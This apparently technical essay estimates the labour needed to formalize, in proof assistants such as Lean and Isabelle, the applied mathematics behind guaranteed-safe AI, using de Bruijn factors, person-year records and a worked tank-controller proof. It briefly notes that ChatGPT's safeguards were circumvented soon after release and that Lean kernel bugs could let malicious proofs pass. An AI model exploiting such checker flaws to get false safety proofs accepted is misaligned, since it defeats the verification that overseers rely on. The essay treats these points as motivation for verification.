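# How much work it would take to formalize the applied mathematics that guaranteed-safe AI needs

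## What guaranteed-safe AI asks of formal mathematics

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that rely on mathematical proof. Developers write a mathematical model of the world in which an AI system will act, and a precise statement of what must not happen there. A computer then checks a proof that the system satisfies the statement within the model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance, citing the users who found ways round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though evaluators had examined it for months. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a related funding programme, Safeguarded AI, since 2024.

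Such proofs draw on differential equations, random processes, control theory and other applied mathematics. Most of this material has been in textbooks for decades, but a computer cannot check a proof that relies on it until a person or an AI system rewrites it in a formal language. Much of it has not yet been rewritten. How soon provable safety could arrive, if it can arrive at all, depends partly on how much work that rewriting takes.

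### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The best known are Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* describes how to use Lean. The user imports definitions and theorems from a library, states a new theorem in the Lean language, and proves it with the help of tactics, which are small programs that fill in steps. Once Lean has checked the proof, the theorem can be used in other proofs.

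A small component called the kernel does nothing except check formal proofs. Tactics and AI systems that write proofs can be much more elaborate, but both must end by producing a complete formal proof for the kernel to check. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore cannot make a false theorem pass. Logicians call this principle the de Bruijn criterion, after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. The course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes its purpose as "not to abolish trust, but to concentrate it" in code that people can inspect. Most of the appeal for AI safety is that an AI system nobody understands or trusts can search for the proof, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on the system's honesty.

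Even a small kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week, either of which would have let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Ramana Kumar found the other, which an attacker could have exploited even against comparator, the procedure Lean recommends for suspect proofs, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). An independently written checker called nanoda did not share Kumar's bug, so an obvious defence is to run several checkers written by different people. This takes little time. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the fastest checker got through Lean's entire main library in 63 seconds.

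The kernel's approval shows only that a theorem follows from the definitions it mentions and the axioms in use, normally three standard ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates this from the question of what the theorem means, which it leaves to human readers. It also recommends checking unreviewed AI-generated proofs as strictly as malicious ones.

### Why definitions come first

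Here is about the simplest theorem anyone can write in Lean, which the software company LambdaClass takes apart in *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The theorem's name is `one_plus_one`. Its statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof after the `:=` is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity". Lean accepts this proof because both sides compute to the same value.

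Even this line depends on earlier definitions. Notes on Lean's *Inductive types* sets out Lean's definition of the natural numbers, which has two clauses: zero is a natural number, and every natural number has a successor. The numeral 2 is shorthand for the successor of the successor of zero. Addition and equality have their own definitions. Without the definition of addition, the theorem would not be a statement at all, and Lean would reject the line before checking any proof.

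Suppose an engineer wants to prove that "the temperature stays in the safe band with probability at least 0.999". Defining probability requires the definition of a measure, which requires a definition of measurable sets. Modeling a temperature under random disturbance requires stochastic processes, and the usual model of continuous noise requires Brownian motion and stochastic integrals. A user can define Brownian motion by listing its properties, but unless somebody proves that a process with those properties exists, every theorem about it could be true only because there is no such process. *Theorem Proving in Lean* describes the standard for formal proof as one in which each step appeals to earlier definitions and theorems "all the way down to basic axioms".

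Users share libraries so that they don't have to build everything from the axioms each time. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, holds about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions by Rothgang's count, many of them automatically generated, and has had 770 contributors. It grew from roughly 170,000 lines in 2020 to about 2.1 million in late 2025, according to *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026). When a textbook relies on material that the library lacks, this prerequisite gap has to be filled first. Such gaps can be several layers deep, and a reader who looks only at the theorem they want will not see them.

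### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues build their framework from three components, and each makes different demands on mathematics.

The world model describes how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. It is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. The set can contain just one distribution, but modellers often cannot assign exact probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 (none) through black-box simulators and expert-audited causal models up to models verified against the laws of physics at level 4. Level 5 needs no model because it requires safety in every possible world. World models draw on whatever mathematics people use to describe change. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), ARIA's first thesis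 for its programme, lists the modelling languages Dalrymple wants to unify: ordinary, partial and stochastic differential equations, several kinds of Markov process, hybrid systems, Petri nets, probabilistic graphical models and more.

The safety specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. That number might be the probability that a controlled machine stays in a safe region, which control engineers specify routinely. Other specifications are much harder to write, such as Dalrymple's example of a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that a controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. This specification needs probability and some logic for describing time and alternatives, but fairly little heavy analysis. It is hard to write because it also needs a definition of "harm", which no library of mathematics will provide.

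The verifier computes or estimates the number that the specification defines for a given system. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad-hoc testing near the bottom, and want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees. A level 9 verifier produces a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

The verifier requires the most formal mathematics. Dalrymple wants AI systems to produce *certificates*, objects that are hard to find but easy to check, such as barrier certificates, contraction metrics and reach-avoid supermartingales. In the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann emphasizes certificates that are themselves neural networks, trained for systems where writing one by hand is hopeless. A certificate, whether a formula or a network, establishes safety only through a theorem stating that any system with such a certificate is safe, and a proof assistant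 cannot use that theorem until its library contains it.

### A worked case: the tank

Suppose a controller heats and cools a tank of chemicals. Let $X_t$ be the tank's deviation from its target temperature, in degrees, after $t$ hours. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, and random disturbances jostle the tank:

$$dX_t = -X_t\,dt + dW_t$$

Here $W_t$ is Brownian motion. The tank starts within 1 degree of the target and is safe while it stays within 10 degrees. The proof must show that it remains safe for four hours with probability at least 0.999.

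The proof uses a barrier function, a quantity that is never negative and that reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region. Take $B(x) = x^4/10{,}000$. Itô's formula, which is the chain rule for processes with noise, gives the average rate at which $B$ grows when the deviation is $x$:

$$\frac{6x^2 - 4x^4}{10{,}000}$$

This is never more than $2.25/10{,}000$ per hour, because $2.25 - 6x^2 + 4x^4$ equals $(2x^2 - 1.5)^2$, and a square cannot be negative. At the start $B$ is at most 0.0001, and over four hours its average rises by at most 0.0009. So if we stop the clock at four hours or when the tank leaves the safe region, whichever comes first, the average of $B$ is at most 0.001. Since $B$ equals 1 whenever the tank has left, the tank leaves within four hours with probability at most 0.001.

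The bound is very loose. In this model the deviation mostly stays within about a degree of zero, and the actual chance of reaching 10 is tiny. The loose bound is still sufficient because the specification requires only a probability of 0.999.

On paper the argument takes half a page. A proof assistant needs all of the following before it will accept it:

- Brownian motion exists and has continuous paths.
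- Integrals against Brownian motion make sense, and the tank's equation has exactly one solution. The usual proof adapts an argument from ordinary differential equations.
- Itô's formula holds for functions like $B$.
- The noise contributes nothing to the average of $B$, even with the clock stopped at a random moment. This takes the theory of martingales (processes with no tendency to drift up or down) and stopping times.
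- A non-negative quantity with average 0.001 reaches 1 with probability at most 0.001. This is Markov's inequality.
- The polynomial above is a square.

The last two are trivial. Nearly all the work is in the first four, none of which involves tanks. Dalrymple cites a 2007 paper by Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas for the barrier method in general.

### Ten subjects

The tank is a toy example, and each step towards a realistic one requires another branch of mathematics. Those steps give a working list of ten subjects.

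| Subject | How it enters the tank example | What the library must then contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary differential equations and dynamical systems | The tank's behaviour with the noise switched off | Existence and uniqueness of solutions; regions that solutions never leave |
| 2. Partial differential equations and Sobolev spaces | Temperature varies from place to place, so the state is a whole function | Solutions of the heat equation, including ones whose derivatives exist only in an averaged sense |
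| 3. Stochastic processes | Random disturbances | Brownian motion, stochastic integrals, Itô's formula, stopping times |
| 4. Markov decision processes | The controller picks from a menu of actions once a minute | Bellman's equation for the best achievable probability of staying safe |
| 5. Control theory with Lyapunov and barrier functions | The function $B$ | Theorems that turn such a function into a guarantee of stability or safety |
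| 6. Hybrid systems | The heater can only be on or off | Behaviour that mixes smooth change with sudden switches; a way to rule out infinitely many switches in finite time |
| 7. Convex optimization | A computer searches for $B$ among thousands of polynomials | Duality theorems; sums of squares as proofs of inequalities |
| 8. Numerical analysis with error bounds | The computer rounds numbers and moves in finite time steps | Proved limits on the resulting error |
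| 9. Learning theory and neural networks | A trained network replaces the proportional rule | Bounds on a network's output over a whole region; bounds on what a finite sample can show |
| 10. Imprecise probability | Engineers know the strength of the noise only to within a range | Sets of distributions and worst-case averages over them |

This list is one reading of the framework. No published source gives it, and other people would draw it up differently. Some entries have more direct support than others. Dalrymple lists differential equations, Markov decision processes and hybrid systems as modelling languages, and barrier functions as certificates. Error bounds come from his open question of whether a proof system could handle numerical approximations to partial differential equations. Imprecise probability follows from the definition of a world model as returning a set of distributions,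 and ARIA's list of *funded projects* includes it among the specialisms the agency has recruited. Convex optimization is more of an inference, based on how people commonly search for barrier functions. The learning-theory half of the ninth entry is also more of an inference, although neural controllers are central to both ARIA theses.

Another author might add temporal logic, causal models or the theory of probabilistic programs. Ammann would surely want category theory, since she is counting on it to serve as the common language for all the others. Her first target for applications is cybersecurity, and a proof that ordinary software has no exploitable bugs may need almost nothing from the table. The ten subjects matter for AI systems that act on physical or uncertain surroundings. They also overlap a good deal. For example, barrier functions for noisy systems need most of the third subject,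 so estimating the work for each subject separately and adding up the results would count some of it twice.

### Lines, years and dollars

People report the effort of formalization in several units, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Lines of formal text are the most common measure and the least consistent. In November 2025, members of the Lean community found that their own counts of Mathlib disagreed with the project's statistics page, apparently because the page included every file in the repository (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2025). *FormaTheoria* (2026), a paper on a very large Lean development in group theory, puts Mathlib at 1.9 million lines in 2025, while *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* gives 2.1 million. This difference of about a tenth hardly matters for a rough estimate, but it shows how much precision to expect from line counts.

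A project's labour, measured in person-years, can differ from the calendar time it takes. Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest packing of spheres, took eleven calendar years and about 20 person-years, according to the comparison in *FormaTheoria*. For AI systems, labour is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and paid for in dollars. A thousand AI agents working in parallel can finish much sooner than one agent working alone, while using as many tokens or more. Dollar figures become outdated because the price of a token changes from one model to the next.

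Some of the work in a formal proof only has to be done once. The formal proof of the odd order theorem, a landmark result about finite groups, runs to about 150,000 lines with its supporting libraries and about 40,000 without them, so nearly three quarters of the text was groundwork that later projects could reuse. The tank proof is similar. Its theorems about Brownian motion and stopping times could be reused for other noisy controllers, while the small identity about a square is specific to this one.

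Dalrymple and colleagues say one advantage of their approach is that verifying each new AI system should take much less work once good specifications and scalable methods exist. The tank example makes verification look easier than it is, because the tank has one variable and its controller fits in half a line. Ammann writes that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size". A system's verification burden is the work of proving it correct divided by the work of building it. Even with all ten subjects in the library, someone would still have to do the proof work for each new controller.

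## How much longer formal text is than ordinary text

One can estimate how much formal text a textbook on stochastic calculus would become by multiplying its page count by the ratio of formal to ordinary text length. People who formalize mathematics have been measuring this ratio since the 1970s.

De Bruijn, who designed Automath, an early language for computer-checked mathematics, observed that ordinary mathematics grows by a steady multiple when translated into it. He called this multiple the "loss factor". In a passage quoted in *The De Bruijn Factor*, by the computer scientist Wiedijk, he wrote that it might be "something like 10 or 20", but "it does not increase if we go further in the book". He was writing about "very meticulous" text, and he thought better abbreviations could lower the number. If the multiple were also steady for textbooks in general, a team could easily plan a project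 by formalizing one chapter, measuring how much longer it became, and multiplying.

### The de Bruijn factor

Wiedijk defined the de Bruijn factor as the size of a formal text divided by the size of the ordinary text it formalizes. He measures size by computer file size, which depends partly on things unrelated to the mathematics. An author who indents with tabs uses one character where another uses eight spaces. TeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians use, writes the symbol ⇔ as `\Leftrightarrow`, which is 15 characters, while a formal language may use `<=>`, which is three. Wiedijk therefore compresses both files, which removes most of this padding. He calls the ratio of the original sizes the apparent factor and the ratio of the compressed sizes the intrinsic factor.

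His main example is Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which develops arithmetic up to the complex numbers. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated the whole book into Automath. The TeX file is 189 kilobytes and the Automath file is 736, so the apparent factor is 3.9. After compression the files are 42 and 155 kilobytes, which gives an intrinsic factor of 3.7. The two factors are close because both files shrink to a little over a fifth of their size.

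Wiedijk's other two measurements used Mizar and covered only a few pages each. A section of a paper on the filtering of digital images gave an intrinsic factor of 3.1, and four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices gave 4.1. These factors are not a clear improvement on the Automath result, although Mizar is a higher-level language. Wiedijk suggests that the image paper's loose style cancelled Mizar's advantage, since the paper leaves several statements unproved and calls them "easily derived". He also writes that the apparent and intrinsic factors are generally about the same, which is true for Landau but less so here, where the apparent factors were 4.6 and 6.7, roughly one and a half times the intrinsic ones.

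### Where the high and low figures come from

The ratio depends on the length of the ordinary text, and authors differ enormously in how much they write down. Džamonja, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2021), in *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL*, point out that Landau spends 173 pages on material that would fit in a tenth of the space. Measured against a book a tenth as long, Jutting's Automath translation of Landau's book would have an apparent factor of about 39.

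Research papers are often as terse as that. Koutsoukou-Argyraki, Li and Paulson (2021), in *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL*, formalized results from three papers in number theory and estimated factors of about 25, 21 and 13. They counted lines and thought Wiedijk's byte counts too precise for something that varies so much from text to text. The formal versions ran to about 1,960, 1,054 and 990 lines, so the originals must have been only 50 to 80 lines each. The main cause was steps that the papers had left out. One paper, for instance, silently uses the fact that for any positive constant $B$

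$$8B\ln n + 1 < \frac{\sqrt{n}}{4}\quad\text{for all large } n.$$

Koutsoukou-Argyraki and colleagues first proved this in 19 lines of limit calculations, then replaced them with a single line that calls `real_asymp`, a tactic for limits that Manuel Eberl had just written. But the tactic could not handle the sequence of prime numbers, and a claim about primes that the paper states without proof still took 56 lines.

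For the Nash-Williams theorem, a result about infinite sets that generalizes Ramsey's theorem, Džamonja and colleagues report that the formal text is at least 20 times as long as the original, again by line count. The central argument grew only from 11 lines to 65, but several lemmas that looked obvious needed longer proofs than that, and the source omits one of the required lemmas. They also attribute the length to their own style, which spells out more than Isabelle needs so that people can read the proofs.

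Counting lines inflates these figures, but probably not by much. John Harrison's formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem, which says that progressions such as 3, 7, 11, 15 contain infinitely many primes, has 1,183 lines against 192 in the original, a ratio of 6.2. When both files are compressed, the ratio is 4.66. If that difference is typical, a factor of 20 by lines would still be about 15 after compression.

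A more recent measurement did use compressed files. Paulson (2025), in *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle*, reports a ratio of 5.6 for a 2023 breakthrough on diagonal Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before it has to contain a uniform cluster of a given size. He calls 5.6 relatively high and gives 4 as the common value. The formalization has about 12,500 lines, many of them spent on the original paper's estimates. One displayed formula in that paper contains two inequalities with no further argument. Paulson needed more than 70 lines to prove a slightly weaker bound, which was enough for the rest of the proof. Many of the paper's claims hold only for sufficiently large numbers, so he also had to define how large and prove that such numbers exist.

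The low end of the range is a theorem about union-closed families, which are collections of sets in which the union of any two members is also a member. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, found that their formal text was slightly smaller than the original paper after compression. They had already formalized the necessary theory of sums of sets for an earlier project. They also had Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends a goal to outside automatic provers and converts their results into an Isabelle proof. The comparison makes the formal text look shorter relative to the proof than it is, because the paper's file includes a literature review and a bibliography, and the proof itself takes only one page. However, 53 of the about 240 formal lines prove things that the paper left to the reader.

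The length of a formal proof also depends on the proof assistant. In *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem*, Carneiro (2016) proved both theorems in Metamath, a deliberately minimal system, and compared his proofs with earlier ones in the proof assistants Isabelle and HOL Light. The figures marked "est." are his estimates.

| | Dirichlet, Metamath | Dirichlet, HOL Light | Prime number theorem, Metamath | Prime number theorem, Isabelle |
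|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 3,595 | 1,183 | 5,100 | 19,713 |
| Compressed bytes | 109,683 | 11,762 | 156,226 | 97,470 |
| De Bruijn factor | 19.9 (est.) | 4.66 | 7.67 (est.) | 4.78 (est.) |
| Working time | 2 weeks | 5 days | 5 weeks | 12 weeks (est.) |
| Time to check | 0.18 s | 450 s | 0.23 s | 1,800 s (est.) |

A Metamath file contains every inference in the proof. An Isabelle or HOL Light file contains instructions from which the computer works out the inferences each time it checks the proof, so the file is shorter but checking takes thousands of times longer. Which proof is longer can depend on the unit of measurement. The Metamath proof of the prime number theorem has about a quarter as many lines as the Isabelle proof, but it is 60% larger in compressed bytes. Metamath already stores its proofs in compressed form, so each line holds much more.

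For Lean, most of the evidence is informal. In *de Bruijn factor of Lean?*, Buzzard (2020) asked other Lean users how to measure the de Bruijn factor, and Bryan Gin-ge Chen calculated it for a short proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a problem about Boolean functions. He got 5.12 with comments and 3.42 without them.

### Whether the factor is constant

Jutting's measurements, as Džamonja and colleagues report them, give some support to de Bruijn's claim that the factor doesn't increase through a book. Jutting counted Automath expressions per German word and found the highest ratio, 6.4, in the chapter that constructs the real numbers. The complex numbers, which come later in the book, had a lower ratio, so the text did not get steadily harder to translate.

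The claim holds up poorly beyond a single careful textbook. Carneiro wrote his two Metamath proofs during the same seven weeks, mostly from the same book, but the ratio was 19.9 for one and 7.67 for the other. The ratio also varies within a single paper. When Džamonja and colleagues formalized Jean Larson's proof of a theorem about infinite ordinals, one 11-line passage became 150 lines and a nine-line paragraph became about 600, a ratio nearly five times as high.

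Factors close to four are common, though. Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* lists ten intrinsic factors, and six of them lie between 3.1 and 4.1. The others range from 0.44 for a page of number theory to 8.8 for an extract from a topology book. Wiedijk attributes the clustering around four to people's tendency to choose texts whose difficulty suits their proof assistant. That makes four an unreliable guide for guaranteed-safe AI, where people have to formalize whatever mathematics the application requires.

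None of the texts above comes from the ten subjects in the previous section either. The closest are probably the irrationality criteria and the Ramsey paper, which rely heavily on limits and numerical estimates, as the analysis behind control theory does. In both cases, the formal text was more than four times as long as the ordinary text. Eberl's tactic gives some reason to expect lower ratios in future, since it has already made one kind of estimate routine.

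### How missing prerequisites inflate the ratio

All these figures hold only if the formal library already contains most of the background the source relies on. When it doesn't, the ratio for a single theorem can be arbitrarily high.

Suppose that every page of ordinary mathematics becomes exactly four pages of formal text. A theorem has a proof of $s$ pages, which relies on $p$ pages of background that nobody has formalized. Anyone who charges the whole job to the theorem gets a ratio of

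$$\frac{4(s+p)}{s} = 4\left(1+\frac{p}{s}\right).$$

For a one-page proof with no missing background, the ratio of formal to ordinary text is 4. If 9 pages of background are missing and must be formalized too, the ratio is 40. With 99 missing pages it is 400, and with 999 it is 4,000. The ratio has no upper limit because a one-page proof can use any amount of background. In each case, though, the library grows by four formal pages for each page of ordinary text it newly covers.

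Suppose the theorem that turned a barrier function into a safety guarantee for the tank takes one page and depends on 300 pages of stochastic calculus that the library lacks. At four formal pages per ordinary page, the first team to formalize it writes 1,204 pages. A second team with another one-page theorem on the same background writes four. Once the library has 100 such theorems, the average is 16 formal pages per page of theorem, and after 300 it is 8. A reader who hears from only one of the two teams will think the subject either hopeless or almost effortless, depending on the team.

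The theory behind the union-closed result was already in Isabelle's library, so the result's low factor leaves out work from earlier projects. But for one of the irrationality papers, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and colleagues had to develop the theory of infinite products, which they then contributed to the library.

Another of the three papers relies on Roth's theorem, a deep result about how closely fractions can approximate certain numbers. The people formalizing the paper knew of no formal proof of the theorem, and the original proof is long, so they made the theorem an explicit assumption. The factor of 13 therefore covers only what follows from it. Assuming a missing prerequisite takes little work, but they recommend it only for fundamental results that many mathematicians have checked. A safety proof could do the same with a textbook theorem about Brownian motion, but its guarantee would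 then depend on someone having stated the theorem correctly in the formal language.

A library's overall ratio may not stay at four either. Buzzard notes that a development in the style of Mathlib can include a lot of supporting code that no textbook mentions, such as small lemmas that make a definition convenient to use. In the same discussion, Carneiro advised leaving this code out of the factor unless the source contains it too. That is sensible for comparing proof assistants, but a budget estimate has to include the code.

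### When an AI system writes the proof

When people write formal proofs by hand, a proof's length is some indication of its difficulty, because each line takes time to write and people look for short routes. An AI system can keep going long after a person would have stopped to look for a better argument, so the length of its proofs may be a weaker indication.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, about eight times the length of Mathlib a year earlier. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a note by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the proof as correct and reports that the code depends directly only on Mathlib.

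Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that it proves the same five theorems, word for word, and passed his checks, as the original had.

Before the short version appeared, volunteers had tried deleting everything that the final theorems never used. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this could remove at most about 8% of the lines, and that the trimmed version never compiled. So the proof used more than nine tenths of its 17 million lines, even though almost all of them turned out to be avoidable. The prerequisite gap was large here too. Only 6.6% of the long version was the final argument, and the rest built tools for it, many of them missing from Mathlib.

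The length of even the short version depends on what is counted. Jay gives 76,000 lines of code, 95,000 with comments, and 113,000 with comments and blank lines. Sernau's group also posted a more readable edition with about 300,000 lines of code. Line counts for the same theorems therefore range from 76,000 to 17 million, so an estimate of the Riemann hypothesis's difficulty based on them could vary by a factor of more than 200.

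No one can calculate a proper de Bruijn factor for either version, because neither has a complete ordinary text to divide by. Wiedijk warned that the factor is objective only when the formal text translates an existing one. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, with the help of several AI systems, but it covers only the original hypothesis and still rests on thirteen unproved assumptions. Jay suggests that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but he converts lines into pages at a fixed rate, so a factor calculated from his figure would only reproduce that rate.

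An accepted AI-written proof sets an upper limit on how much formal text a theorem needs, but the limit can be very loose. For this theorem, 17 million lines would have been far too high an estimate. Long proofs also take computing time, though a modest amount. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, and the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one, by Jay's account. Checking the compiled proof is quicker still. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, timed one independent checker at under 28 minutes on the full 17-million-line version.

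### Text size and working time

For a carefully written textbook whose prerequisites are already in the library, a planner could reasonably expect human formalizers to produce three to six times as much text as the original, measured by compressed size. For terse research papers, 10 to 25 times is a safer estimate. These ratios predict file size and are a poor guide to how long the work will take.

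In Carneiro's table, the Metamath proof of the prime number theorem is longer after compression than the Isabelle proof, but it took five weeks, compared with an estimated twelve for Isabelle. That is about 31,000 compressed bytes a week for Metamath and 8,000 for Isabelle. The Isabelle team was also working twelve years earlier, with a smaller library to build on. For the Riemann hypothesis, the shorter text took more work because Sernau and his colleagues spent several days rewriting a finished proof.

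Some of the most difficult work in formalization adds almost no text. While formalizing the paper that relies on Roth's theorem, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and colleagues found a claim that was false as printed. It puzzled them for some time, and they worked out a modified theorem with a different proof. Then the paper's authors explained by email that "for each real number" should have read "there exists a real number".

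## Person-years recorded in past projects

Few teams record their working time, so it is harder to determine after a project ends than the size of the formal text. The table covers six well-known formalizations that people completed with little or no AI help.

| Project and proof assistant | Source | Formal text | People | Calendar time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem, Isabelle | Parts of a number theory textbook | 30,000 lines | 4, all part-time | March 2003 to September 2004 | 0.5 to 0.7, reconstructed |
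| Odd order theorem, Rocq | 250 pages | 40,000 lines, or 150,000 with libraries | 15 | 6 years | At most 90 |
| Kepler conjecture, HOL Light and Isabelle | 300 pages and three computer programs | 500,000 lines | 22 | 2003 to 2014 | 20, estimated by the project's leader |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment, Lean | – | – | 18 | Finished July 2022 | – |
| Carleson's theorem, Lean | 30 pages | 35,600 lines | 14, and 14 more with small contributions | June 2024 to July 2025 | At most 30 |
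| seL4 kernel, Isabelle | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines | – | – | 20 for the proof, counted by the team |

The "at most" figures are the number of people multiplied by the calendar time, which assumes everyone worked on nothing else, so the true figures must be much lower. None of the totals appears to come from timesheets. The seL4 team came closest to keeping a log, since it can split its total into stages, some only weeks long.

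### Where the totals come from

The prime number theorem says roughly how many primes lie below a large number. In *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem*, Avigad, Donnelly and colleagues (2006) called the question of how long their work took "hard to answer with any precision". It was a side project for all four. Three each worked about half-time for one summer, and the fourth worked a few hours a week for a summer. Three half-time summers make about 16 full-time weeks. If everything else took another 8 to 16 weeks, the total would be 0.5 to 0.7 person-years. Carneiro estimated only 12 weeks for the same proof, but he also counted fewer lines, so he probably left out some of the supporting libraries.

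The figure of 20 person-years for the Kepler conjecture is an estimate from *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024). Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the conjecture in 1998, and Hales then rewrote the whole argument to make it easier to formalize. The revised text approached 600 pages at one point, but it became much shorter after 2007, when Christian Marchal published a better way of dividing up the space around the balls. Until shortly before the end, Hales decided each week that revising the proof would help more than formalizing it, so some of the 20 person-years may have gone into ordinary mathematics. The eleven calendar years are also misleading, because major work on the text began only in 2008, when the project got funding, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015).

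The formal proof of the odd order theorem has no published total in person-years. Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues describe a six-year effort by 15 authors in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*. They write that the most time-consuming part was "getting the base and intermediate libraries right", and they reorganized these libraries after each batch of new material.

Carleson's theorem says that the Fourier series of a reasonable periodic function converges to the function at almost every point. Its formalization shows how much work can come before the first line of formal proof. Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, started from a careful 30-page proof written for experts. After briefly trying to formalize it directly, they decided they needed a blueprint, a much more detailed proof that someone outside the field could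 follow one lemma at a time. The blueprint has 179 lemmas. The version by Becker, van Doorn and colleagues (2024), in *Carleson operators on doubling metric measure spaces*, is more than 126 pages long, although about a quarter of that derives the classical theorem from a more general one. Floris van Doorn also wrote formal statements of most of the lemmas in advance. Planning began in autumn 2023, so the 13 months in the table leave out a good deal of mathematicians' time.

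Of these projects, the Liquid Tensor Experiment has the least detailed record of the work involved. It checked a theorem of Peter Scholze's that involves so many kinds of objects that he could not keep them all in mind. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023) puts the team at about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists.

### Output per person-year

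Dividing size by labour gives a rate for three of the projects:

- The Kepler team produced 25,000 lines per person-year and covered 15 pages of ordinary text.
- The seL4 team produced 10,000 lines per person-year.
- The prime number team produced 35,000 to 50,000 lines per person-year. This leaves out about a sixth of its text, which it either inherited or did not use in the proof.

The fastest rate is at least three times the slowest, but the difference is weak evidence of who worked harder. *FormaTheoria* compares two formal versions of the odd order theorem and warns that "Lines of code measure volume, not quality or effort". It also notes that one project may count as its own code what another gets from a library.

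The upper limits on labour for the odd order theorem and Carleson's theorem imply output of at least about 1,700 and 1,200 lines per person-year, respectively. These lower limits are too low to be useful for planning. The projects also differ in lines written per page of source, which does not depend on the hours worked. The odd order team wrote 160 lines per page of its sources, excluding the libraries, while the Carleson team wrote almost 1,200 per page of the original paper. Even per page of the blueprint, the Carleson team wrote about 280.

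Avigad also timed a few stages of the prime number proof in eight-hour working days. By the end he could formalize about a page of the textbook per day. One passage of three and a half pages took three and a half days and became 1,600 lines, and the last five pages took five days and became 4,000 lines. At that speed, a person would formalize about 220 pages in a year, nearly 15 times the Kepler rate.

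Plans should not assume 220 a day, because Avigad could keep up that pace only for short stretches, and by then the team had already built the libraries he needed. The stages he timed took ten and a half days, less than a tenth of the 110 to 155 days that the whole project took if the reconstruction above is right. The rest went on learning Isabelle and the number theory, gathering basic facts about primes and logarithms, and proving earlier results that the final argument relies on. An estimate extrapolated from the last chapter alone would have been much too low.

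### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small program at the centre of an operating system, and its proof shows that the C code does what a formal specification describes. The group that built it, Trustworthy Systems, gives a total of about 25 person-years for design, documentation, implementation and verification. The proof took about 20 person-years. Of those, 9 went on tools, libraries and a formal treatment of the programming languages, and 11 on proofs about seL4 itself.

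Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Its verification burden is about 9 if all the proof work counts, and 5 if only the work specific to seL4 does. The team expected that a similar kernel would need 6 person-years of proof with the tools already in place, which would bring the burden below 3. The burden of 5 that people often quote for seL4 comes from dividing all 20 person-years of proof work by the 4 person-years that a standard estimation formula predicts for building a system of this size, instead of by the actual 2.2.

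Most of the proof work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. A control engineer does something similar when looking for a region that a system never leaves.

Because each invariant has to hold for every operation, the work a change requires depends on how many invariants it disturbs. One simple new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Another feature, for faster communication between programs, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, which was 17% of the original proof effort. The developer of a verified AI system would have to do similar work for every update.

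### Wiedijk's 140 person-years

Single projects don't show how much work it would take to build a whole library. Around 2000, Wiedijk tried to work this out in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker* by multiplying several rough guesses, as Drake's equation does for the number of civilizations in the galaxy. He thought the library should contain what all mathematicians take for granted, roughly the content of an undergraduate degree, so that they could start formalizing new work routinely.

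| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 12 | The degree programmes of six Dutch universities, which were almost identical |
| Textbook pages per subject | 400 | A guess |
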